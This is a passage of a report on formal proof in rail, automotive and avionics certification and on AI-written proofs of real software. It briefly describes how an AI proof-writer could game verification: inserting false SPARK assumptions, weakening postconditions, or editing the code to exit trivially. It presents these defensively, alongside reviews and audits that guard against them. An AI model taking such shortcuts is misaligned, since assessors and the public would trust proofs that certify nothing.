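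The supplier ran no unit tests on the modules developed in B. According to the Atelier B paper, the remaining functional, integration and on-site tests found no bugs in the proved software, and none had appeared in service when the paper was written. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims more than 25 years of reliability. CLEARSY develops Atelier B, so it has an interest in the claim, but it also quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP, the Paris transport operator, who recalled in 1998 that "the software was almost perfect the first time".

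The best evidence comes from the tests run after the proofs. Engineers expect integration and functional tests to find coding errors that unit tests missed, and on line 14 they apparently found none. This supports dropping unit tests for software built this way. It gives less support for dropping the later tests, which also check things the proofs don't cover, such as whether the model was right and whether the software works with the equipment.

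Line 14's long record in service is harder to interpret, because nobody built a second version of its software using testing alone to show how many bugs the proofs prevented. Conventionally developed software can also have a good safety record, as the avionics figures in the previous section show, although a claim of no known bugs is much stronger than a claim of no deaths. The accounts come from the operator, the supplier and the tool's developer, all of whom had reasons to call the project a success.

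The team was also unusually expert. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999), which uses the line's original name, cites two internal handbooks, one on using B and one on validating it. A company that lacks this experience and buys AI-written proofs could not expect the same results just because the proof checker accepts the proofs.

### Later projects and where the effort went

Siemens used B again on New York's Canarsie line, in a project that ended around 2006. According to another mailing-list message, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, the safety software on board the trains was by itself larger than all of line 14's. The message breaks down the work:

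| Work on the Canarsie line | Effort in person-months |
|---|---|
| Formalising the software requirements | 28 |
| Refining the model to Ada code | 9 |
| Interactive proof | 9 |
| Functional testing | 9 |

Half of these 55 person-months went into formalising the requirements and only about a sixth into proofs. If an AI system had done all the interactive proof, most of the human effort would have remained. AI might also help with the formalising, but people would still have to review the result.

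The same message describes a project with 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. Engineers proved 3.3% of these interactively in 4.6 person-months, or about fifteen per working day. These proofs were far smaller than those for seL4. With B, engineers can shape the design to be easy to prove, whereas the seL4 team had to deal with low-level C.

The driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport, which opened in April 2007, shows how far the method had scaled. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* reports 256,653 lines of B, 186,440 lines of safety-related Ada and 62,056 proofs for the controllers that manage sections of the track. CLEARSY separately counts the controllers' 30,632 lines of Ada that were not safety-critical. A claim that proved software has no known bugs should likewise be read as covering only the proved part.

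These large projects don't show that proof has become routine in rail. According to CENELEC's description of formal methods, examining every possible state "is rarely done in practice today", except for critical components, because real systems are too complex. The best-known successes also involve the same few organisations, especially RATP, Siemens and CLEARSY.

### Checking interlocking data

An interlocking is the system that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes for trains. Suppliers often write one general program and configure it for each station with data about the track, signals and points. Even if the program is proved, an error in the data can be as dangerous as an error in the code.

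Suppose route 1 uses track sections A, B and C, and route 2 uses C and D. Both need C, so the station's data must mark them as conflicting. The general rule is:

```
for all routes r and s:
if r and s share a track section, then conflict(r, s) = true
```

A station with 200 routes has 19,900 pairs of routes. A person checking them by hand could easily miss one, but a computer can check them all and list every pair that breaks the rule. Because the data is finite, this exhaustive check amounts to a proof.

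Proving that the interlocking never lets two conflicting routes be set at once is harder, because the state of the station keeps changing. One method uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a formula. Engineers first show that the property holds when the system starts. They then use the solver to look for a state where the property holds but could fail one step later. If no such state exists, the property always holds. If the solver finds one, the interlocking may still be safe, because it might never reach that state. Engineers then have to add a condition that rules the state out, and prove that condition too.

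EN 50716 highly recommends formal proof of data at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but neither of the approved combinations includes it, so a supplier can use checklists, reviews and tests instead without explaining why. Functional testing of the data is mandatory at every level, even if the supplier has a proof. This is sensible because the proof checks the data against the rules, not against the railway. If a surveyor recorded the wrong position for section C, the data could satisfy every rule and still be wrong.

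### Why rail used proof earlier

Timing is part of the explanation. In *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin (2017) dates the operator's use of formal methods to the arrival of computers in safety-critical equipment, which had previously relied on relays designed to fail safely. RATP's first computerised train protection system, SACEM on the RER A line, came before line 14, and a modernisation programme that included interlockings came later. RATP therefore took up proof while it was still working out how to trust software, whereas Airbus had to fit proofs into an established process based on tests.

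RATP also had influence as a large customer. According to the Atelier B paper, RATP promoted and supported both the method and the tool. An operator that buys a whole line and will run it for decades can ask suppliers for proofs, and it benefits directly if those proofs reduce later faults.

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Railway standards* describes the CENELEC rail standards as a general industrial safety standard adapted in light of successful projects, including SACEM and line 14. The practice was accepted before the standards recommended it, roughly the reverse of what happened with DO-333.

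Train protection is also easier to specify than flight control. Much of it consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a section is occupied or two routes conflict, and these are simple to express in logic. A train can respond safely to most kinds of doubt by stopping, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so a specification for its controls must also cover how they keep working when something has failed.

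## How automotive standards credit proof

ISO 26262 recommends formal verification less strongly than the rail standard does. It also leaves suppliers more room to argue that a proof should replace a test. The chip maker NVIDIA has published an argument that a fully proved piece of software needs no unit tests, even at ASIL D, the highest level.

### Who reads the evidence

ISO 26262 is not law, but carmakers can require it in contracts with their suppliers. Whether anyone outside the industry reads the evidence depends on where the car is sold.

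In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority reads the software evidence before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some vehicles afterwards and investigates suspected defects, so it may see a proof only after something has gone wrong. In 2010, for example, it asked NASA engineers to examine Toyota's throttle software after drivers reported unexpected acceleration.

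Europe, Japan and many other countries use vehicle regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The national authority that approves a vehicle type relies on a "technical service" to run tests and examine documents. NVIDIA names the German KBA and the British VCA among the authorities, and TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland among the technical services. The UN regulations on steering and braking require the manufacturer to explain the safety concept of complex electronic systems, outline the software architecture and identify the design methods and tools. A technical service could ask to see a proof, but these regulations don't specify how much credit to give it.

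At ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires an in-house assessor to be independent of the development department in management, resources and authority to release the product. An outside assessor may be a firm that acts as a technical service in other work, but its certificate is an expert opinion that the product meets the standard and doesn't replace type approval.

### The ratings in Part 6

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, its tables rate each method as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither recommended nor discouraged (o). Synopsys and Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022) each reproduce the 2018 ratings for verifying software units, the smallest pieces that developers verify separately. Both companies have sold verification tools, but their copies agree at ASIL D, the only level Ansys covers.

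| Method in ISO 26262, Part 6 | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static analysis by abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Pair programming | + | + | + | + |
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
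| Fault injection tests | + | + | + | ++ |
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC coverage | + | + | + | ++ |

Semi-formal verification uses notations that have strict rules of form but may not fully define their meaning, such as many engineering diagrams. The last three rows are measures of structural coverage. Statement coverage counts the lines that the tests ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that the tests reached. MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

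At ASIL D, formal verification has the same rating as pair programming, in which two people write code together. NVIDIA does not require pair programming because its engineers are spread around the world and often work from home. A supplier could presumably choose not to use formal verification for equally practical reasons.

The ratings for static analysis are also odd. The standard recommends static code analysis more strongly than abstract interpretation, although static code analysis is the broader category and includes tools that can miss errors. Synopsys lists its bug finder, Coverity, as support for both semi-formal and formal verification, but Coverity's safety documentation covers the risk of false negatives, meaning errors that the tool fails to report. ISO 26262 defines formal verification as proving a system correct against a formal specification, and a tool that can miss errors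 does not do that. An assessor therefore needs to check what a tool establishes, whichever row of the table its vendor cites.

### What a supplier may argue

The unit verification methods are alternatives, so a supplier chooses a combination instead of using them all. It should prefer the more strongly recommended methods, but it may also use methods that the table doesn't list. It must give a rationale for why its choice satisfies the underlying requirement. The clause that Ansys reproduces calls for "an appropriate combination of methods" and lists what the evidence must show:

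- The unit meets the requirements for its design and implementation.
- The source code matches the design.
- The unit respects the interface between hardware and software.
- There are grounds for confidence that it contains no unintended functions.
- It has enough resources, such as memory and processing time.
- It implements the safety measures that came out of the safety analysis.

A proof that a function satisfies its contract is direct evidence that the code matches the design. The proof doesn't establish whether the function will finish in time, so the supplier needs a separate analysis or measurement for that.

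ISO 26262 has no supplement comparable to DO-333, the avionics supplement on formal methods. Suppliers therefore have more freedom to propose conditions for replacing a test with a proof, and assessors have less guidance for judging those conditions.

NVIDIA's process is for software written in SPARK, the provable subset of Ada. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* goes through the standard clause by clause and concludes that requirements verified by the SPARK prover need no unit tests, because the proofs "provide enough confidence". Engineers still write tests for every requirement they haven't proved.

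NVIDIA's *Unit Verification* applies similar reasoning to structural coverage. The process normally requires statement coverage at ASIL A, statement and decision coverage at ASIL B and C, and statement and MC/DC coverage at ASIL D. Proving requirements can reduce the coverage a unit needs. Suppose a unit is written entirely in provable SPARK and has nine requirements at ASIL D and one at ASIL B. If the team proves the nine ASIL D requirements, the unit needs only the coverage for ASIL B. If the team proves all ten, the unit needs no structural coverage.

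NVIDIA argues that this complies with ISO 26262 because the coverage measures are recommendations and the prover covers all the formal requirements. The first point fits the wording of the standard. But covering all the formal requirements doesn't rule out unintended code, so NVIDIA adds checks like those in DO-333, several of them manual.

Fault injection is harder to replace. Engineers deliberately corrupt the software or its data to see what happens. NVIDIA treats these tests as a way to fill coverage gaps at ASIL D, so a fully proved unit would not need them. But they can also show how the software behaves when hardware damages data. In the brake function from the first section, a single flipped bit could change `limit` from 1600 to 5696. That is within the permitted range, so the proof still applies, and the function leaves the brake off at 170 km/h. Something else has to detect the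 corrupted value. ISO 26262 also highly recommends fault injection at ASIL D when developers integrate the software and when they test all of it, so they could skip it for proved units and still use it at those two stages.

The process also guards against a shortcut an AI system could take. SPARK lets a programmer insert a statement that the prover assumes is true, and a false assumption can make a faulty program provable. Under NVIDIA's rules, a reviewer searches the source code for these statements and examines the justification for each. Engineers must also link each assumption to tests showing that it holds in practice.

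NVIDIA's *Unit Design* warns that some proofs may take more time than a team has, and that the team must then verify those properties in other ways. Producing proofs faster would help here, but not with the topics that NVIDIA's *Introduction* places outside the process, such as software architecture, concurrency and safety analysis.

### Excluding run-time errors

Carmakers and their suppliers also use a more limited kind of proof, which shows only that the program will run without certain errors, such as dividing by zero or writing outside an array. Kastner et al. (2017) point out that the aviation, rail and automotive standards all make the absence of such errors a verification goal, though mostly indirectly.

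Consider a line of code for anti-lock brakes that calculates how much a wheel is slipping, as a percentage of the car's speed:

```
if (car > 50)
    slip = 100 * (car - wheel) / car;
```

Suppose both speeds are whole numbers from 0 to 3000, in tenths of a km/h. An abstract interpreter tracks these ranges instead of trying individual speeds. After the `if`, `car` is between 51 and 3000, so the code can't divide by zero. The difference between the speeds is between −2949 and 3000, and multiplying by 100 gives a range from −294,900 to 300,000. That range fits in a 32-bit integer but not in a 16-bit one, whose maximum is 32,767. On a processor with 16-bit integers, the tool would report a possible overflow.

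This analysis doesn't require a written specification, so it is much easier to adopt than unit proof, but it establishes less. If the programmer had typed `wheel - car`, the slip would have the wrong sign, yet the line would still be free of run-time errors.

Astrée, a commercial tool from AbsInt, works in this way. *Analyze This! Sound Static Analysis for Integration Verification of Large-Scale Automotive Software* (2019) describes how engineers can use it on whole programs as well as single units. According to AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis*, Bosch Automotive Steering replaced older tools with Astrée and a companion product in a 2018 pilot, and Bosch then bought a worldwide licence. AbsInt reports "significant savings" but gives no amount. The same page offers somewhat better evidence for the tool itself, reporting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found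 in 2020 that Astrée met its criteria for sound analysis. That finding supports relying on the tool's results, but it doesn't measure whether cars have fewer faults.

### SPARK and operating systems in cars

Claims for fuller proofs of car software have less independent support. AdaCore's *Investing in SPARK* reports that NVIDIA chose Ada and SPARK for some of its most critical software components, to reach the highest assurance level for its DriveOS operating system. AdaCore, which sells the tools, claims an "exceptionally low defect density" but gives no defect counts, costs or share of code proved.

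eeNews Europe's *Nvidia drives Ada and SPARK into driverless cars* reports that TÜV SÜD certified DriveOS to ASIL D on NVIDIA's Orin chip. This is more independent evidence that the system met the standard. It doesn't show that TÜV SÜD accepted a proof in place of any particular test, or that the whole operating system has been proved.

An operating system is a sensible place to use proof. Under ISO 26262, software with several integrity levels on one computer must all meet the highest level among them, unless the supplier shows that the less critical parts can't interfere with the more critical ones. An operating system can enforce that separation, as can a hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share a computer. The code that enforces it must meet the highest level of any software it protects. A proof about this small piece of code could therefore spare a supplier from developing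 much larger programs to ASIL D, the strictest level. The proof of the seL4 kernel shows that such a proof is technically possible, but public figures for such proofs in production cars are scarce.

Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, also chose SPARK. Just Auto's *Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL)* reports that in 2018 Zenseact compared several formal methods because it wanted to satisfy the standard's recommendations at ASIL C and D. It had hoped to do this in C++ but found the language too complex. So even a weak recommendation can influence a supplier's choice, although the article may be promotional.

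*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) reports that engineers at the truck maker Scania found formal verification too time-consuming to use extensively. By contrast, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Formal verification for functional safety* claims that unit proofs give higher quality than tests at lower cost. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute that develops such methods, offers no figures and no automotive comparison. The two accounts may well concern different kinds of proof. Scania's experience suggests that proofs would be used more widely if they took less time, but it predates the recent AI systems.

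It is also hard to say how many faults in cars more proofs would prevent. AdaCore cites a press report that software fixes account for more than one in five recalls. But a software update can fix a coding error, correct a bad requirement or work around faulty hardware. Anyone estimating the benefit of proof would have to separate these causes.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by system malfunctions. A driver-assistance system can also be dangerous when every component works as designed, for example if its camera can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It directs developers to look for situations in which the design is inadequate, including ones that nobody has yet thought of.

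An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. US investigators found that its automated driving system had detected her more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. They also found that the system's designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A proof that the code met the designers' requirements would not have prevented the crash, because those requirements left out this case.

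Proof is also hard to apply to learned perception. Engineers can't write a precondition and postcondition for "this image contains a pedestrian" because nobody has an exact definition in terms of pixels. They can prove limited properties of some neural networks, such as that small changes to a particular image don't change the answer, but this doesn't show that the answer was right. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) observes that some ISO 26262 requirements, such as code inspection and conventional structural coverage, also make little sense for a trained network.

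Proof remains useful for the ordinary code around the network. A developer could prove that the car brakes whenever the perception system reports an obstacle within stopping distance. The perception system would be part of the trusted base, and if it missed the obstacle, the proved code would not brake the car, even though the proof still held. Developers need other evidence for the perception system, including simulation, road tests and data from varied conditions.

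ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data that developers use to train and evaluate it. Like the rail standard's rating for AI, it concerns AI in the product, not AI that writes proofs during development.

### The next edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies. ISO (2018) lists Part 6 as reviewed and confirmed in 2024, and according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, work on its replacement began in October 2024. Other parts have reached their second working drafts. According to ISS's *ISO/WD 26262-1.2* and the Albanian standards body DPS, comments closed on 3 March 2026 for Part 1, which covers vocabulary, and Part 8, which includes the rules on software tools.

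Several steps normally follow a working draft. ISO (2026) explains that a committee draft goes to the technical committee for study, and that the draft international standard that follows needs approval from at least 75% of the members voting. A final draft then goes to a confirmation vote. UL, a safety certification company, forecast in *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new version would be published no earlier than 2027. Working drafts were still under discussion in March 2026, so even the end of 2027 looks optimistic.

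ISO does not publish its working drafts, and nothing public indicates that the new edition will rate formal verification differently or set rules for AI-written code and proofs. UL expected the revision to adapt Part 6 to machine learning and extend an annex on configuring it. Those changes concern learned software in the car. The automotive committee still has time to distinguish AI in the product from AI in the tools, as the rail committee is now doing by amending its standard.

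## What AI changes in the cost and reach of proofs

Scania's engineers found formal verification too slow to use widely, and the best-known figures on proof effort supported them. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about ten times the effort that *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives for building the kernel, and it has 23 lines for every line of code. The CompCert compiler needed about eight lines of proof per line of code, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post on the website of Dafny, a programming language built for proof.

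AI systems can now do much of the work of writing proofs. In 2026 several groups used them to prove properties of programs that few teams would have tried to verify by hand, including a whole operating system kernel in compiled form. But the properties vary a lot, and some guarantee much less than correct behaviour.

### How a model and a checker find a proof

The rail example stopped before the software had to search an array for the lowest speed limit. In C, the search might look like this:

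```
m = limit[0];
for (i = 1; i < n; i++)
    if (limit[i] < m) m = limit[i];
```

Suppose the array has at least one entry, and the postcondition is that `m` is no greater than any of the `n` limits. Because the code contains a loop, the proof needs a loop invariant. An AI model might first propose this one:

```
m ≤ limit[k]  for every k from 0 to i
```

The checker needs the invariant to hold when the loop starts, with `i` equal to 1. If the first two limits are 1600 and 800, `m` is 1600 and `limit[1]` is 800, so the invariant is false. The checker rejects the proof, and the error message goes back to the model, which tries again:

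```
m ≤ limit[k]  for every k from 0 to i − 1
```

At the start, the invariant covers only `limit[0]`, which `m` equals. Each pass compares `m` with `limit[i]` and sets `m` to the smaller value, so the invariant still holds after `i` increases by one. When the loop ends, `i` equals `n`, so the invariant covers the whole array, which is the postcondition, and the checker accepts the proof.

The wrong guess used a little computing time and does not appear in the finished proof. For this reason, Kleppmann considers proof writing "one of the best applications for LLMs" (large language models). He also expects AI to increase the demand for proofs, because he would rather have an AI prove its own code correct than have people review it.

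This works only if the model can't change the problem. A model that is allowed to edit the postcondition can weaken it until the proof is easy. A model that is allowed to edit the program can make it exit immediately, which makes it trivial to prove that the program never crashes. The people who run the loop must therefore prevent changes to the statement and the code, or check every change.

The loop may also never finish. A failed attempt does not always produce a counterexample, so a long run of failures could mean either that the statement is false or that the model has not yet found a proof. Someone has to decide when to stop paying for more attempts.

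### Crash-freedom in 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the broadest of these projects, a collaboration with the formal methods company Theorem. The two companies started from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests many open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library has one or more harnesses, short programs that pass a string of bytes to some of the library's functions.

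Lim and colleagues describe how the project turned these harnesses into proofs:

1. A compiler builds the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash.
2. Software combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement to prove. For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program must end normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion.
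3. Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, and Rocq's core checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that instead.

Nobody writes a specification by hand or needs to read the proofs. The fourth step lets Claude patch the program, so the researchers penalised patches, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch.

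Claude's no-crash proofs covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so 239 appears to be the number of successes rather than attempts. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is about 33 lines per instruction.

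Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way, some of which had gone undetected for years. The bugs OpenNET describes include a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Lim and colleagues note that some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. The proofs cover all possible inputs under 64 MB, while even years of fuzzing can try only a minute fraction of them, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

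### What a crash proof leaves out

Proving that software never crashes, like proving the absence of the run-time errors that Astrée checks for, falls far short of proving that it behaves correctly. Some harnesses check more. For example, one might compress a file, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. A proof that this harness never fails also establishes that compression loses no data. But most requirements in an avionics or rail specification have no such harness.

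A proof about a harness also covers only the way that harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data from a stream. The harness opens the stream, makes one read of up to 64 bytes and closes it. The read function wrongly limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains. A single read from the start is always safe, so the proof succeeds. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end.

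Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can turn the input into any legal sequence of calls to the library, so a proof would cover every correct use of it. Proving these harnesses is harder, so they have published them for 29 libraries as a challenge. They research fuzzing and are promoting their own method, but anyone can check the example by hand.

Airbus's unit proofs avoid this gap. A contract covers every call that meets its precondition, regardless of earlier calls, as long as the precondition describes the stored state the function depends on. A supplier who wants certification credit would therefore do better to give an AI system a contract than a test.

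The model of the computer also limits the result to programs with a single thread, no libraries loaded at run time and a fixed amount of memory. Many safety-critical systems run several tasks at once and respond to interrupts, which this model does not include. Most also use processors other than RISC-V, so someone would have to repeat the proof with a model of the right processor.

Two smaller results in the same project concern correct behaviour. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which compresses data, matches the published format. The project also generated an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the disagreements were all known edge cases. The proof relies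 on a written account of CPython's semantics, so only the random tests compared the interpreter with CPython itself.

### A whole kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, went much further with a single program. They used Claude Code agents to write proofs verifying xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. The kernel was not designed for verification. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. Its proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 per line of code, roughly ten times the ratio for seL4. The work took 102 days, including building the framework.

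The proof covers the compiled kernel, so it does not rely on the compiler being correct. The model of the computer includes eight processor cores, interrupts, a disk and power cuts at any moment. Within that model, user programs cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, and the files on disk stay consistent after a power cut. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved that if someone types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a list of permitted errors, such as a message that a program failed to start.

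They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. They also found a bug in the RISC-V model they took from RISC-V International, the body that maintains the processor standard. That model is part of the trusted base, so an assessor who receives a proof about machine code should ask for evidence that the processor model is right, even if it comes from an official source.

The theorem restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that never printed would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running the kernel shows it does produce output, so the proof is not vacuous. But an equivalent theorem about a train computer would hold even if the computer never sent the brake command. Control software also needs a guarantee that the command arrives by a deadline.

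The same gap matters when such a kernel is used to separate software with different integrity levels, as ISO 26262 allows. The proof shows that user programs cannot corrupt the kernel, but not that every program keeps making progress, so a faulty entertainment program might still keep the brake software from running. The proof also doesn't rule out data leaking from one program to another.

People still did a lot of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Both are experts in operating systems, and a supplier without such experts should expect slower progress. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's announcement, so the two results are not fully independent.

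### A messaging app and a compiler

Google DeepMind has reported a similar result with its own system, AlphaProof Code. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that its agents had used Lean, another proof assistant, to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. Such protection is a stronger property than the absence of crashes, because a program can run without crashing while a coding error exposes its users' messages.

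EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library. DeepMind gives the proof's length as over three million lines, and EconoTimes gives it as about 6.5 million. They may be counting different things, and length is a poor guide to how much a proof covers.

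A smaller experiment allows a more direct comparison with human experts. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, worked on CertiCoq, a compiler for the programming language inside Rocq. One of its early steps can rewrite a program in either of two ways. Experts had taken several months to prove that the first way preserves the program's meaning. The second way gives every intermediate result a name:

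```
f(g(x))    becomes    let y = g(x) in f(y)
```

One of the project's researchers had tried to prove this version by hand but put it aside because it was complex and time was short. Claude Code produced the proof in about 96 hours, using the experts' earlier proof as a template. Paraskevopoulou gave guidance in ordinary language and reviewed the results but wrote no Rocq proofs. The new proof was over 40% longer than the experts' proof.

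The comparison favors Claude, because the experts had to invent the technique and Claude had a template to adapt. Claude did notice that the experts' argument does not carry over for programs that run forever, and proved this with a counterexample. The main theorem therefore covers only programs that finish. Control software usually runs in a loop until someone switches it off, so a compiler for it would also need a proof for programs that run forever. Cheaper compiler proofs would still be useful, because they can support property preservation.

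### Software closer to certification

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) is the closest match to tools already used in certified software. It concerns Ada and SPARK, the languages NVIDIA chose for parts of its car software. In it, AI agents write security software and the annotations that SPARK's prover, GNATprove, needs. GNATprove then accepts or rejects each proof obligation, often giving a counterexample if it cannot prove one.

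Besides using the prover, the method runs the code on official test values whose correct results are known, connects it to independent programs such as OpenSSL, and checks that its running time does not reveal secret data. Only the tests against other programs check how the software behaves in a real exchange of messages. But the agent writes the annotations as well as the code, so it could repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

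The Dafny developers' tool, dafny-annotator, instead adds hints such as loop invariants to a program whose specification already exists. A similar tool might suit Airbus, whose engineers wrote invariants by hand for 336 functions. Hints are safer to delegate than specifications, because a mistaken hint makes the proof fail, while a mistaken specification can let faulty code through.

The best evidence that AI can prove full functional correctness in production code comes from cryptographic libraries. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which built a new proof of curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses. Three people had originally spent five months verifying that library. CryptoProver also verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, and changed no executable code in either library. It started from the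 contracts for the libraries' public functions and a trusted collection of mathematical facts, which people still have to supply and check.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports about 5,100 AI-written theorems with 125,000 lines of proof. Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of them. More than half of the proof text is in proofs of under 100 lines, which suggests that much of the work consisted of modest steps rather than a few very hard ones. The AI-written proofs are more verbose than human ones.

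Cryptography is an unusually favourable case because public standards define its algorithms almost as exactly as a program would. High-level requirements for aircraft, by contrast, are usually written in English. In *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help turn English requirements for nine systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin into formal ones. They then used a separate tool, ESBMC, to check the systems against those requirements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the study is a poor guide to what current models can do, but the nine systems resemble certified software more closely than a messaging app does.

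No certified aircraft, train or car is publicly known to rely on an AI-written proof for certification credit. The 2026 projects described here were research or security work, and none had to satisfy an assessor. The lack of examples is weak evidence that assessors would refuse such a proof, because the strongest results are months old and qualification can take many years, as it did for CompCert.

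### What a thousand lines costs

We can roughly compare the costs of these projects by assuming that an engineer costs $200,000 a year and works 220 days, or about $900 a day.

| Work | Basis | Cost per 1,000 lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Expert proof of low-level C | seL4: 20 person-years for 8,700 lines | $460,000 |
| Expert proof of code designed for it | A rail project in B: 4.6 person-months of interactive proof for 158,000 lines | $500 |
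| AI proof directed by experts | xv6: 102 days for 6,657 lines, assuming two people full-time | $17,000, plus AI usage |
| AI usage alone | Cryptographic code in Rust: "a few dollars" a line, taken as $3 to $5 | $3,000 to $5,000 |
| Unit testing | Assumed: an engineer tests 10 to 50 lines a day | $18,000 to $91,000 |

The unit testing figure is assumed rather than measured, and real costs depend on the integrity level. The rows also cover different things. The seL4 and xv6 proofs establish different properties, the rail figure excludes modelling and refinement, and the cryptography figure excludes people's time and varies widely between algorithms.

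Even so, the differences are large enough to be informative. On these assumptions, the labour for seL4 cost about 27 times as much per line as the labour for xv6. But AI usage for the cryptographic code cost more per line than people's interactive proofs for the rail project. AI can therefore save little where engineers design software to be provable, as Siemens and Airbus do. It makes the biggest difference for existing low-level code, which hardly anyone could afford to prove before.

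For a supplier deciding whether to replace unit tests, people's time matters more than the price of AI. If its engineers test 20 lines a day, testing a thousand lines takes 50 days and costs about $45,000. If AI usage costs $5,000, the proof is cheaper as long as the extra work on contracts, assumptions and review takes less than about 44 days. If AI usage were free, that limit would rise only to 50 days.

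The extra work may be well below the limit. On New York's Canarsie line, formalising the requirements took at most about six working days per thousand lines, though the team already knew the method well. Avionics developers have to write low-level requirements whether they use tests or proofs, so the extra work would be only in making those requirements more exact. At level A, they would also need someone other than the author to check many of the results.

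Some costs recur with every release. Airbus's tools can often repeat a proof automatically, but if a change breaks an AI-written proof of 600,000 lines, engineers are unlikely to repair it by hand. The supplier would have to pay for a model to repair or replace the proof, and would need access to a capable model for as long as it maintains the software, which can be decades for a train.

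## Checking that the specification says what is meant

A proof checker compares code with a specification, but it can't tell whether the specification says what the engineers meant, so a valid proof can cover an unsafe program. DO-333 already requires someone to review the translation from English into a formal specification, but AI systems can write specifications faster than people can review them. The assessor needs ways to find a bad specification without redoing the whole project.

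### Valid proofs about a bad brake

With the second case that the avionics section added, the brake function's specification is:

```
Precondition:   0 ≤ speed ≤ 6000  and  0 ≤ limit ≤ 6000
Postcondition:  if speed > limit, then brake = true
                if speed ≤ limit, then brake = false
```

Each row below makes one change and gives code that a prover would then accept.

| Change | Code that a prover accepts | Result |
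|---|---|---|
| Leave out the second line of the postcondition | `brake = true;` | The train never moves |
| Add to the precondition that `speed ≤ 600` and `speed ≥ 1000` | `brake = false;` | The train never brakes |
| Demand braking only if `limit > 0` as well | `brake = (limit > 0 && speed > limit);` | The train runs past a stop signal |
| Keep the text, but connect a sensor that reports whole km/h | `brake = (speed > limit);` | The train ignores most limits |

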